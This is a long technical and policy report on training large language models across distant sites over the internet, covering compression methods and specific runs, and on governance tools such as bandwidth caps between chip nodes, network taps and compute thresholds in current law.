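Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 in 2024 on up to 14 nodes in different places, using DiLoCo with 8-bit messages. The nodes trained for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent 8.3 minutes exchanging updates. Sending 8 bits per parameter every 100 steps averages 0.08 bits per parameter per step, 200 times less than ordinary training. The model was weak even for its size. Llama 2 7B, which is smaller but was trained on twice as much text, scores higher on MMLU, at 41.7%.

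Nous Research's Consilience was trained with almost five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 but scored lower on all seven tests that Lidin and colleagues ran. Its MMLU score was no better than guessing. Compression may be partly responsible, since Consilience's optimizer sent a compressed update at every step. But its training data also included a lot of code and text in many languages, which these English-language tests don't cover, and the checkpoint came from a project still under way.

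Both of those runs admitted only approved participants. Anyone with at least eight B200 chips could join Covenant-72B, and the cryptocurrency network Bittensor paid participants for useful work. At least 70 participants contributed at some point, with an average of 16.9 per round. In each round, a participant trained for 20 minutes, uploaded its compressed update to commercial cloud storage and downloaded everyone else's. The whole run took about 5,500 rounds of about 200 million tokens each, or about 80 days.

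A training run that anyone can join needs a defence against participants who send useless or harmful updates. The organisers' software applied a participant's update to the model and measured whether the loss fell on a small sample of text. It also compared how much the update helped on the text assigned to that participant with how much it helped on other text. Participants lost points if their updates helped more on the other text, because this suggested that they had copied someone else's work. The software also rescaled the updates so that no single one could dominate the average.

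Participation in the run was lower than the organisers expected, so they held the learning rate constant for 13,500 extra steps to reach their target number of tokens. Progress stalled late in training until they shrank the shared updates by about a third.

Lidin and colleagues report an average of 70 seconds of communication per round, on connections limited to 500 Mbps for downloads and 110 Mbps for uploads. These figures are hard to reconcile with the size of the updates. At 0.22 bits per parameter, each update is about 2 GB, which takes 2.4 minutes to upload at 110 Mbps. Downloading 19 of them takes 10 minutes at 500 Mbps, and doing so in 70 seconds would take more than 4 Gbps. Perhaps the connections were faster than stated, or some transfers overlapped with computing. At the stated speeds and without overlap, the chips would have been computing only a little over 60% of the time. Averaged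 over a full round, each participant uploads at about 12 Mbps and downloads at about 235 Mbps.

### How good Covenant-72B is

Covenant-72B did about as well as two models of similar size that their developers trained in ordinary data centres:

| | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 (65B) | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training FLOP | 4.8 × 10^23 | 5.5 × 10^23 | 8.4 × 10^23 |
| MMLU | 67.1% | 65.5% | 65.6% |
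| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8% | 53.8% | 57.4% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 80.6% | 82.9% | 84.3% |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 75.9% | 76.4% | 80.4% |

This is good evidence that heavy compression doesn't ruin a large model. It doesn't show how much quality was lost to compression, because the models also differ in their training text, tokenizers and recipes, as Lidin and colleagues acknowledge. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and developers have since become much better at selecting web text. Covenant-72B also finished its training on a higher-quality mixture that was about 27% instructions and answers, which may have helped on exam questions. A controlled test would require training the same model on the same text in one data centre, which would cost about as much as the original run. Without that test, the best estimate is still the small-scale result for similar settings,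 where compression raised perplexity by between 5% and 22%.

The results after fine-tuning are more mixed. The chat version of Covenant-72B beats both rivals at following precise instructions and at competition mathematics. It scores 63.9% on school mathematics, compared with 79.0% for K2, and trails both rivals on a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, fairly describes the model in *ImportAI 449* as a standard one that people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024, though a bit old-fashioned in 2026.

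### The memory each participant needs

Compressing the messages doesn't shrink the model that each participant has to train. By NVIDIA's accounting for Llama-405B, the weights, gradients and optimizer records take 18 bytes per parameter, not counting activations. At that rate, a 72-billion-parameter model needs 1.3 TB, and eight B200 chips hold about 1.4 TB. Covenant-72B barely fitted, and its software had to keep moving data between the chips and ordinary memory. The leftovers from compression stayed in ordinary memory while a participant trained, then moved onto the chips during an exchange while the optimizer records moved off.

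At the same 18 bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model needs 18 TB of memory, or about 100 B200 chips at every site. Eight B200s cost about $50 an hour to rent in mid-2026, so each participant would pay more than $600 an hour. Few volunteers could afford that, though a company or a government could.

The alternative is to split each copy of the model between participants, who must then exchange activations at every step. Macrocosmos, another company on the Bittensor network, tried this in 2026 with a 100-billion-parameter model. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that the company spread three copies of the model over 48 single A100 chips in five American data centres. Each copy was split across 16 chips in sequence, with a few layers on each.

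Macrocosmos changed the model itself, because rounding activations to fewer bits would not have saved nearly enough. The model has a narrow section at each hand-over that passes on 64 times fewer numbers, and it is trained with these sections from the start. This cut each transfer from 140.6 MB to 2.2 MB. At the participants' median upload speed of 856 Mbps, the transfer time fell from 1.3 seconds to 0.02 seconds. Pluralis Research has used a related method on models with about 8 billion parameters, making activations up to 100 times smaller.

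During the training phases, Orion-100B ran at about 65% of the speed of the same chips in one data centre. Cruz calls the compression lossless, which presumably means that models learn as well with the narrow sections as without them. The run doesn't show whether this holds for a finished model with 100 billion parameters, because Macrocosmos stopped it after two days and 1.1 billion tokens to save money. Covenant-72B was trained on 1,000 times as many tokens, which would take nearly four years at Orion-100B's average speed of 9,000 tokens per second.

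Splitting a model over older chips makes it cheaper to take part, but each FLOP costs more. Sixteen A100s rent for about $20 an hour and eight B200s for $50, but the B200s can do three to four times as much arithmetic in that hour.

### The promised trillion-parameter run

Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026, a month after announcing its model. Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves, who goes by Const, relaunched the training project as Teutonic. TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking* quotes him as writing, "We are going to train 1 Trillion." BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* put the run in mid-to-late May.

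The project released a much smaller model. Its download page, dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, lists 8.6 billion parameters and describes a competition that ran from June 2 to August 10, 2026. A second page, greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*, offers a 110-billion-parameter successor that still had random weights and no pretraining, but the account that posted it has no obvious link to the project. Neither page mentions a trillion-parameter run, and there is no public sign that one took place.

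Teutonic-I's participants also trained separately instead of pooling their computing as Covenant-72B's did. Each participant downloaded the current best model, trained it with any data and hardware they chose, and submitted the whole trained model. A submission replaced the current best model if a statistical test showed that it predicted text better by a set margin. This happened in 203 of 2,163 contests, about once every eight hours.

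This method needs very little bandwidth, because a 16-bit copy of the model is only 17 GB and participants exchange nothing while they train. But the model improves only as fast as one participant can improve it, and the work behind the other 90% of submissions is wasted, so the method is a poor way to combine many small sites into the equivalent of a large one.

Teutonic-I scores 75.3% on MMLU, eight points above Covenant-72B, with less than an eighth of the parameters. If that result is correct, better data and training recipes raised exam scores more than Covenant's extra size did. According to the download page, nobody has reproduced the scores. The page has no information about what the training data was or whether anyone checked it for test questions.

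By parameters, the largest run since Covenant-72B is Orion-100B. By computing, nothing larger has appeared.

### What more replicas cost

Controlled experiments are a better guide than comparisons between named models to how much a developer loses by spreading a run over more sites, because they change only the number of replicas. Charles, Teston and colleagues ran the main set, which tested DiLoCo, for *Communication-efficient language model training scales reliably and robustly* (2025). From their tables, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that going from one replica to eight has the same effect on quality as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5.

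If every further eightfold increase costs another factor of 1.5, a run with M replicas needs

1.5^(log M ÷ log 8) ≈ M^0.2

times as much computing as a centralised one. That is about 1.8 times for 20 replicas, 2.5 for 100 and 6 for 10,000. The last figure is Epoch AI's, and it describes the estimate as naive, since nobody has trained a language model with anything like 10,000 replicas. The loss arises because the replicas drift apart between exchanges, and averaging cancels much of what they don't share.

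A sixfold penalty would be ruinous for a company competing on cost, but it would matter less to a developer with plenty of chips in many places who wanted to avoid putting them together. Charles and colleagues also found that DiLoCo does better relative to ordinary training as models get larger, so the penalty at frontier scale may be smaller than these figures suggest.

DiLoCo has another weakness on unreliable connections, because all replicas have to wait for the slowest one before they can exchange updates. Google researchers removed this wait in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). Their replicas train continuously and send pieces of their weights to a central program. The program waits until a minimum number of replicas has reported, gives the others a short grace period if there is time, and updates the shared model without the rest. It gives each replica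 a weight of

tokens processed × (tokens processed ÷ steps taken)

counted since the last exchange. A replica that has fallen behind therefore has less influence. One that fails altogether collects the current weights when it returns and carries on.

Google designed this for its own data centres. If each chip fails once a year on average, a system with 2.4 million chips has a failure every 13 seconds, and in ordinary training each failure interrupts the whole system. In simulations of such a system, the chips did useful work 18% of the time. That rose to 40% if the software could continue with fewer chips after a failure, and to 86% with 16 decoupled replicas. The researchers report model quality comparable to ordinary training on text and image tasks, for both conventional and mixture-of-experts models. Those quality results come from real training runs, which used thousands of chips rather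 than millions.

Decoupled DiLoCo gives the largest developers a reason unrelated to bandwidth or regulation to adopt loosely connected training, so they are likely to improve the methods and learn what works at scale whether or not anyone restricts their connections. Each of Google's replicas still holds a full copy of the model, so the memory requirement remains.

### The distance to the frontier

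Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet had used about 1,000 times less computing than leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B used about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, so 1,000 times as much would put those leading models at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI also estimates that the computing used in frontier runs grows fivefold a year. If that has continued since Grok 4 came out in July 2025, the largest frontier runs now use around 5 × 10^27 FLOP, or 10,000 times as much as Covenant-72B.

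| Run or resource | FLOP | Compared with Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1 |
| Marin 535B, a university-led project | 2.7 × 10^24 | 6 |
| Network the size of Folding@home, for 100 days | 2 × 10^25 | 40 |
| Leading models of 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | 1,000 |
| Leading models of late 2026, extrapolated | about 5 × 10^27 | 10,000 |
| Site costing as much as Bitcoin's hardware | 3 × 10^27 | 6,000 |

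Training runs over the internet are still modest compared with what one academic group can plan on a single cluster. The Marin project began at Stanford University. According to Huxiu's *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026), it started training a 535-billion-parameter model in August 2026 and planned to take three months. It uses 11 NVIDIA systems with 72 chips each, or 792 in total. The planned run is nearly six times the size of the largest that anyone has completed over the internet.

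Epoch AI doesn't think bandwidth explains why training runs over the internet have been so small. INTELLECT-1 used only local steps and 8-bit messages to reduce communication. Sending a quarter of the entries at 4 bits would allow a model eight times larger on the same connections. Developers usually increase the training text in proportion to the model, so training it would take 64 times the computing. Overlapping the exchanges with training would allow the model to double in size again, which would quadruple the computing. Together, these changes would raise INTELLECT-1's 6 × 10^22 FLOP to about 1.5 × 10^25 without faster connections. Epoch AI notes that many of the techniques haven't been tested at scale or in combination, and it expects some to fail.

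Finding chips is harder because their owners must be persuaded to contribute. About 15.7 million H100-equivalents existed at the end of 2025, and the largest single site held less than 2% of them, so there is plenty of capacity elsewhere. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, is the largest precedent for donated computing. A network the size of Folding@home at its peak could have trained a model like GPT-4 in 100 days. Bitcoin is the largest precedent for paid participation. Its machines can't train AI models, but the roughly $30 billion their owners have invested would buy a gigawatt data centre. From these two cases, Epoch AI concludes that training networks could grow between 30-fold and 3,000-fold.

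The compute used for training over the internet grew about 20-fold a year from 2020 to 2025. If that continued while frontier training compute grew fivefold a year, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years, though Epoch AI doubts this will happen this decade. Later growth supports that doubt. Covenant-72B, in March 2026, used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 did in late 2024, which is growth of nearly fivefold a year, no faster than the frontier. Nobody has finished a larger run over the internet in the nine months since.

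These difficulties arise in networks that have to recruit their participants. A company or government that already owned 100,000 chips in ten buildings would not face them, and it could afford faster connections than the volunteers had. The runs so far show that the method works at 72 billion parameters with about 20 sites. Only a rich developer could test how far the method scales with such a developer's resources, and Google's experiments are the closest public evidence.

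### Reinforcement learning over the internet

Much of a current model's skill comes from training after pretraining, and some of that training needs far less communication than pretraining does. Reinforcement learning is mostly inference, so scattered machines can generate the model's trial answers without exchanging data with each other. Software then scores the answers, and training makes the better ones more likely.

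Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 over the ordinary internet in 2025, in what Epoch AI describes as the largest run of its kind. It started from QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba. More than 800 nodes generated solutions, which a central group of chips used to train the model. The nodes used four times as much computing as the training chips, partly because the software discarded groups of attempts with identical scores, which were no use for training.

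A node sends only about 20 kilobytes for a 10,000-token solution, but it has to download far more to keep its weights up to date. At 16 bits, QwQ-32B's weights take up 64 GB, which takes 85 minutes to download on a 100 Mbps line. Asynchronous training makes this tolerable by letting the nodes work with weights that are often two to five updates old while the next version downloads. Prime Intellect trained its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a single data centre.

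Most of those 64 GB are redundant, because few of the stored weights change in any one update. A 16-bit BF16 number near 0.01 can only move in steps of about 0.00006. Reinforcement learning often uses a learning rate around 0.000001, so a typical correction is about a sixtieth of a step, too small to change the stored weight. The training chips keep more precise copies in which the corrections add up, and only about one stored weight in sixty moves to the next value in each update. Listing which weights moved, and in which direction, takes about 0.14 bits per parameter with an ideal code. For QwQ-32B, that is under 600 MB instead of 64 GB, and the receiving nodes still get exactly the same weights. The saving depends on the learning rate and on the size of the weights, since smaller weights move more often.

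Reinforcement learning changes a fairly small share of a model's weights, even over a whole run. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* that it altered only 5% to 30% of the parameters in the models they examined. Sending only the altered weights and their positions would take about 1 to 6 bits per model parameter for the entire run.

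### Adapters and very small updates

Developers can also restrict training so that there is less to send. With LoRA, the original weights stay frozen and training produces only a small adapter. The adapter has the same row-and-column form as a PowerSGD message, but it holds the change from the whole of training. Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced the method in *LoRA* (2021) and applied it to GPT-3, whose 175 billion parameters take up 350 GB. Their adapter took up about 35 MB, 10,000 times less.

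An adapter that small can hold what a model learns through reinforcement learning, because scores contain little information. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit, so a million scored attempts provide at most a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. In pretraining, text carries about 3.3 bits per token for a model with a perplexity of 10, so 1.1 trillion tokens contain about 450 GB. John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab (2025) make this argument in *LoRA Without Regret*, and in their tests even the smallest adapters matched full training in reinforcement learning. Adapters fell behind in ordinary supervised training once the data exceeded what they could hold, so the results don't carry over to pretraining.

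Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues took the idea to an extreme in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026). They trained a Qwen2.5 model with about 8 billion parameters to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by adjusting 13 numbers that take up 26 bytes. That is too little space to hold school mathematics, so nearly all of it must already have been in the model's weights, and training mainly got the model to use it.

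### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies avoid sending gradients altogether. In each round, every machine adds a different pattern of random noise to the model's weights and scores the altered model on some problems. The new weights are

new weights = old weights + α × average of (score × noise)

where α sets the size of the update, and the scores are measured relative to their average. Noise that raised the score is added, and noise that lowered it is subtracted.

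Any computer can regenerate the noise from its random seed, so the machines send only their seeds and scores, and each one works out the update. Salimans, Ho and colleagues at OpenAI showed in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that this works across more than a thousand processors, though their networks were tiny by current standards. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), Qiu, Gan and colleagues used it to fine-tune language models with up to 8 billion parameters, with only 30 noise patterns per round. At eight bytes for a seed and a score, a round takes 240 bytes regardless of model size, whereas a 16-bit gradient for the largest of those models takes 16 GB.

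| Training after pretraining | Parameters in the model | Message per update |
|---|---|---|
| All weights at 16 bits | 32 billion | 64 GB |
| Changed weights only, ideal code | 32 billion | about 0.6 GB |
| LoRA adapter | 175 billion | 35 MB |
| Evolution strategies, 30 noise patterns | 8 billion | 240 bytes |
| Thirteen trained parameters | about 8 billion | 26 bytes |

Evolution strategies also need less memory, since they use no gradients or optimizer state. Each machine needs little more memory than it would to run the model.

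Random noise is a very inefficient way to search. With 8 billion parameters, 30 random directions capture on average only 30 parts in 8 billion of a gradient's squared length. Fine-tuning succeeds anyway, probably because a well-trained model can improve at a task in many ways, so even a few random changes are likely to include some that help. A model with random weights lacks this advantage. Sarkar and colleagues did pretrain a small language model from scratch in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025), but they needed far more noise patterns per round.

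Every result in the table starts from a model that somebody had already pretrained at great expense. Developers without such a model can't use these methods to avoid the network traffic that pretraining requires. But several companies now publish the weights of very strong models, and anyone who downloads one can continue its training over connections that would be far too slow to pretrain it.

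## Bandwidth limits between groups of chips

The training runs over the internet used connections of hundreds of megabits per second. An interconnect limit would restrict each node in a data centre to far less, perhaps 8 Mbps, which is slower than most home broadband. Such a link could carry text to users but not a large model's gradients. A company or government that had promised not to train large models could therefore keep serving the ones it has, and inspectors could check the promise without seeing its code, data or weights.

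### From fixed sets to speed caps

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, proposed the idea in January 2024 under the name "fixed set". They were looking for technical ways to exempt advanced chips from US export controls, according to their working paper's subtitle, as reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. Presumably, a chip that could never join a large cluster would be safer to sell abroad.

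*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a fixed set, in which the manufacturer would assemble some chips into a node and authorise each one to exchange data at full speed only with the others. Links out of the node would be very slow, and the chips would stop working if they detected unauthorised changes. Repairs would be awkward, because chips in large clusters fail fairly often and a replacement wouldn't belong to the original set.

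The same paper describes a looser version, the adjustable cap. Each chip has a cryptographic identity and checks another chip's identity before exchanging data with it. A chip can connect to a limited number of others, and only a trusted body such as a regulator can raise that limit.

Both versions need new chips. Scher and Thiergart adapted the idea for existing chips by moving the limit to the network equipment between nodes. They suggest a physical switch with two positions, one for about 400 Gbps and one for 1 Mbps, so that cameras and visiting inspectors can see which is in use. They expect engineers could have this ready in under two years. But a government that leaves the agreement can restore full speed just as easily.

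### How low the cap can go

Scher and Thiergart based their figure on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained mostly in nodes of 128 H100 chips, with one step about every 6.2 seconds. Each node had to send and receive a full gradient per step:

812 GB ÷ 6.2 seconds = 131 GB/s in each direction

The estimate for inference starts from a published test in which 16 chips processed 5,000 tokens of users' text per second. At the same rate per chip, a 128-chip node would process 40,000 tokens per second, which requires 85 KB/s at 17 bits per token. By this estimate, training needed about 1.5 million times more bandwidth than inference.

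To allow for better training methods, they then assumed that developers could exchange updates 100 times less often and make each one 100 times smaller, which reduces the training traffic to 13.1 MB/s. A cap of 1 Mbps (125 KB/s) would still slow this training about a hundredfold while leaving room for inference. The combined 10,000-fold reduction was a generous assumption, since Covenant-72B reduced what each replica sends by a factor of about 2,200.

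However, inference now needs more bandwidth than they estimated. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's figures for DeepSeek-R1 come to 20 KB/s per chip. At that rate, a 128-chip node needs about 2.6 MB/s, 30 times the 2024 figure, and a 1 Mbps cap would severely limit it. A cap has to rise as chips serve users faster, and every increase also helps training.

Loading a model quickly also requires exceeding the limit. At 1 Mbps, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B would take 75 days to arrive. Scher and Thiergart would allow full-speed transfers at intervals, perhaps once every 48 hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest sending the weights through a server that the inspectors trust, which would confirm that the file is a permitted model before passing it on.

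### The July 2026 test

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on real chips in July 2026. They rented two nodes from Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two A100 chips, and connected them with a single 100 Gbps link. A small program on each node counted the bytes going in and out and reported them every 15 seconds. They then ran permitted and forbidden work and compared the traffic:

| Work | Model | Traffic between nodes |
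|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Llama 3.1 8B and a small Mixtral mixture of experts | 2–3 GB/s |
| DiLoCo training, exchange every 500 steps | Llama 3.1 8B | almost none, then bursts of 150–200 MB/s |
| Writing text | Llama 2 70B | about 10 KB/s |
| Generating images | Stable Diffusion XL | peaks of about 700 KB/s |
| Generating five-second videos | Wan2.2 | below 1 MB/s, with long gaps |

From these results they propose a cap of 1 MB/s, or 8 Mbps. Ordinary training used 2,000 to 3,000 times that much bandwidth, while all the inference stayed below the cap once the models had loaded. Video was less of a problem than images because each clip takes so long to compute that little data leaves the node.

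DiLoCo cut a training run's total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but its bursts were still more than a hundred times the cap and plainly visible. A hard cap of 1 MB/s would also have slowed the run a lot, because sending 100 GB would take 28 hours. The ordinary run lasted about an hour and a half, judging by its total traffic and speed.

This test is good evidence that inspectors can tell ordinary training from inference, but weaker evidence that they can do so with a determined developer. It used plain DiLoCo, which doesn't compress its messages, so it didn't measure how visible compressed training would be. An uncompressed update for an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 GB at 16 bits, while SparseLoCo would send about 0.2 GB. The visibility of that traffic hardly matters for a model this size, because one well-equipped node can train it without using the capped links.

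Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge other limitations. Their test models fitted on one or two chips, whereas production systems use dozens, with much faster connections inside each node. The monitoring program runs on the inspected party's own machines, so that party controls the readings and could easily fake them. The researchers didn't test reinforcement learning or adapters. They also didn't test research experiments, which take up much of the industry's computing, or non-AI work such as weather simulation. Data centres that do such work might need an exemption or a different kind of inspection.

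The cap also needs to be adjusted for the size of the node. The image test produced one picture every two seconds. If traffic grew in proportion to the number of chips, a 72-chip node generating images would peak at about 25 MB/s, far above the cap. Even generating text, the node would exceed the cap, at 1.4 MB/s.

### The margin against compressed training

Nobody has tried to run strongly compressed training under a cap like this. A rough calculation with Covenant-72B's figures gives an idea of the margin. After each 20 minutes of computing, collecting about 2 GB from each of 20 participants means downloading 40 GB:

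40 GB ÷ 1 MB/s = 40,000 seconds, or about 11 hours

Eleven hours is 33 times as long as 20 minutes, so training under the cap would be more than 30 times slower even with the strongest compression anyone has demonstrated at scale. Covenant-72B took about 80 days, and the same run under the cap would take about seven years.

Most of this margin comes from downloading every update separately instead of receiving one compressed total from a central server. No one has shown that a central server would work for a large language model at SparseLoCo's level of compression. If it did, each node would have to move only 2 GB each way per round, and the margin would be much smaller:

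| Cap on an eight-chip node, each way | Slowdown, 20 separate updates | Slowdown, one combined update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MB/s | 33 times | 1.7 times |
| 2 GB per hour | 60 times | 3 times |
| 160 KB/s (20 KB/s per chip) | 210 times | 10 times |
| 125 KB/s (1 Mbps) | 270 times | 13 times |

The third row is the most useful for setting a cap, because current inference needs 20 KB/s per chip. An eight-chip node doesn't need 1 MB/s to serve text, and allowing that much would remove most of the protection. As with upload limits, compressing the text would allow an even lower cap.

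A cap per chip should protect about as well when models are larger. At a trillion parameters, an update is 27 GB and each node needs about 110 chips to hold the model. Those chips would do a round's computing in the same 20 minutes, but their combined cap would be about 2.2 MB/s. Collecting 20 updates would take nearly three days, again about 200 times as long as the computing.

The margin is smaller when developers split a model by layers across nodes. Scher and Thiergart imagine a model spread over 128 nodes, each holding a part as large as Llama 3.1 405B. If each node passed on 5,000 numbers per token, a 1 Mbps link would carry 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 with hundredfold compression. They find the compressed rate about 2,000 times slower than Llama's own training, which processed 2.6 million tokens per second.

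That comparison overstates how much the cap slows training. A model 128 times as large needs about 128 times as much computing per token, so the same chips with fast links would process only about 20,000 tokens per second. The cap would then slow them 16-fold, and a 1 MB/s cap would slow them only twofold. The model would have about 50 trillion parameters, so nobody is likely to train it soon. But hundredfold compression of activations was a guess in 2024, and Macrocosmos has since reported 64-fold compression and Pluralis Research up to 100-fold, though not in a finished large model. Whoever sets a cap should check it against compression of activations as well as gradients.

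### What would erode the margin

An ideal code for the positions in SparseLoCo's messages would shrink updates enough to reduce the 33-fold slowdown to 22-fold. Sending fewer entries or exchanging them less often would reduce it further but lower the model's quality. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) warns that better distributed training may quickly weaken fixed sets, and recommends using them only alongside mechanisms that track or limit total computing.

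The cap applies only between nodes, so developers could avoid it by building larger nodes. Training Covenant-72B used about 135 B200 chips at a time, and a single node with 72 B200s could do the same work in about five months. That node would need about 4,000 years to match the estimated compute of the largest training runs of late 2026, and a node of 10,000 chips would need about 30 years, so this is not yet a route to the frontier. An agreement therefore has to limit the size of nodes as well as the speed of the links between them. Scher and Thiergart suggest a limit of 128 chips, which is enough to serve large models efficiently.

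A developer could also accept a longer training run. Waiting seven years for a model like Covenant-72B would be pointless, because it would be badly out of date by then. But a threefold slowdown would extend an 80-day run to eight months, which a government might well tolerate. Better algorithms also help a developer who is willing to wait, because they reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability.

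The biggest gap in a bandwidth cap is training after pretraining, much of which already sends very little data between groups of chips. A 35 MB adapter for GPT-3, for example, would cross a 1 MB/s link in 35 seconds. Reinforcement learning consists mostly of inference, which the cap is designed to allow. Scher and Thiergart add that developers might eventually use most of their compute to generate training text with existing models, and a cap would not slow that work either. A cap can therefore hold back the pretraining of large models, but it offers little assurance that nobody is improving models that already exist.

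### Stronger versions of the limit

Capping the total volume of data is the simplest improvement. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's monitor raises an alert when more than 2 GB crosses between nodes in an hour, which they consider much more reliable than alerts based on momentary speed. Scher and Thiergart would also cap each node's incoming and outgoing data separately, based on the work it is declared to do. In their Llama example, a 128-chip node reads text at up to 85 KB/s but writes it at up to 17 KB/s, or about 1.5 GB a day. At that outgoing cap, sending a 2 GB update would take 33 hours, even if a server combined the updates afterwards. Today's faster chips would need a higher cap, but limiting each direction separately would still help. Image generators would need their own nodes with extra oversight.

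Enforcing the cap in hardware would address the worst weakness of the July test, which was that the inspected party controlled the software. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Amodo, an engineering company, built a prototype in 2026 that uses DPUs, network cards with their own processors, to limit the bandwidth of each tray of chips. Network cards suit this because all traffic to other servers passes through them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) cites as a precedent Amazon's Nitro system, which uses such cards to keep cloud customers' virtual machines apart. NVIDIA's ConnectX-8 card can process 800 Gbps and has built-in encryption hardware.

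A regulator could also enforce a limit by requiring chips to encrypt everything they send and controlling how many other chips receive the keys. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, the H100 already encrypts traffic to its host computer, but encrypting the faster links between chips would probably need additional hardware. Limits built into the chips themselves are further off, because new chips take years to design and even longer to replace the old ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of such proposals, calls networking restrictions "technically contentious" and notes that no chip yet has a bandwidth limit designed for governance.

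Inspectors could also check what the traffic contains. A network tap copies the data on a link without interrupting it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a scheme in which taps record random samples of what enters and leaves the chips, and inspectors compare the samples with what the operator declared. To protect secrets, a tap can record a hash instead of the data. A hash is a short fingerprint from which nobody can reconstruct the data. The operator keeps the data and has to produce it if challenged. A separate, isolated cluster can then rerun the declared work to check whether the result matches.

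In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that the equipment to tap a data centre's traffic with the outside world would cost under 0.01% of the data centre's total cost, and the equipment to tap traffic between its machines would cost 0.2–1.5%. Stock exchanges already use hardware that can read traffic at 800 Gbps. Optical fibre is fairly easy to tap, because a passive splitter can divert some of the light. The copper cables inside racks are much harder to tap, and Cankaya expects suitable equipment to take at least a year to reach production.

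*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a design that records all the traffic entering and leaving a data centre. This doesn't directly prevent secret work inside, but it makes the results hard to take out. Tapping traffic only at the data centre's edge would miss some violations. Taps between the machines would add a second check by capturing the gradients and activations.

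Taps could also cover the training that a speed cap misses. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system that could distinguish training from inference and confirm that an operator runs only approved models for permitted purposes. An operator who had secretly fine-tuned a model would then have trouble using it on the monitored chips. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that an agreement needs this level of detail, because knowing only whether chips are doing training or inference reveals too little about what an operator is doing.

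These checks are much more complicated than a cap, and important parts are still unproven, including how to stop operators from hiding data in ordinary traffic. A basic monitor like Sarbakysh and Moskvin's takes a couple of weeks of engineering and reveals almost nothing about the work. Companies could install one voluntarily now, but inspectors who don't trust the operator would need at least the hardware version.

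## Compute thresholds and cluster registration

Inspectors can limit bandwidth in a data centre only if they know it exists. Governments use compute thresholds to learn who is training the largest models, and some proposals add a register of chip clusters to show where the training happens. Compression leaves a training run's FLOP count unchanged but could let a developer spread the run over sites too small to require registration.

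### The rules in December 2026

| Rule | Model threshold | Cluster threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | none | in force, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | none | in force since 1 January 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | 10^20 operations per second | revoked in January 2025 |
| Draft treaty | 10^24 FLOP | 16 H100-equivalents | proposal |

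Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP must evaluate them for safety and try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the European Commission can now inspect such models, restrict their access to the market and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that keeping a model in-house may not exempt it. The Commission can also designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts this power with the higher thresholds in American bills.

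California's law covers a developer once it starts training a model that it intends to take past 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), doesn't adjust the count for numerical precision, so switching to 8-bit arithmetic doesn't lower it. A covered developer must publish basic information about the model when releasing it and report serious incidents within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework.

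New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. New York uses the same compute benchmark as California, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, was the only one of the American measures that covered clusters as well as models. It required the Commerce Department to collect reports on training runs above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the data was mainly biological sequences. Owners of large clusters would also have had to report each cluster's location and computing power. In a draft rule published in the Federal Register (2024), the department proposed collecting these reports every quarter, including plans for the following six months.

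The draft defined a large cluster as machines joined by data-centre networking faster than 300 Gbit/s, with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second (quoted in Steptoe's *BIS proposes new reporting requirements for advanced AI models and computing clusters*). About 100,000 H100s would reach that compute threshold. The order had set the network speed at 100 Gbit/s (Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce issues proposal to require reporting*).

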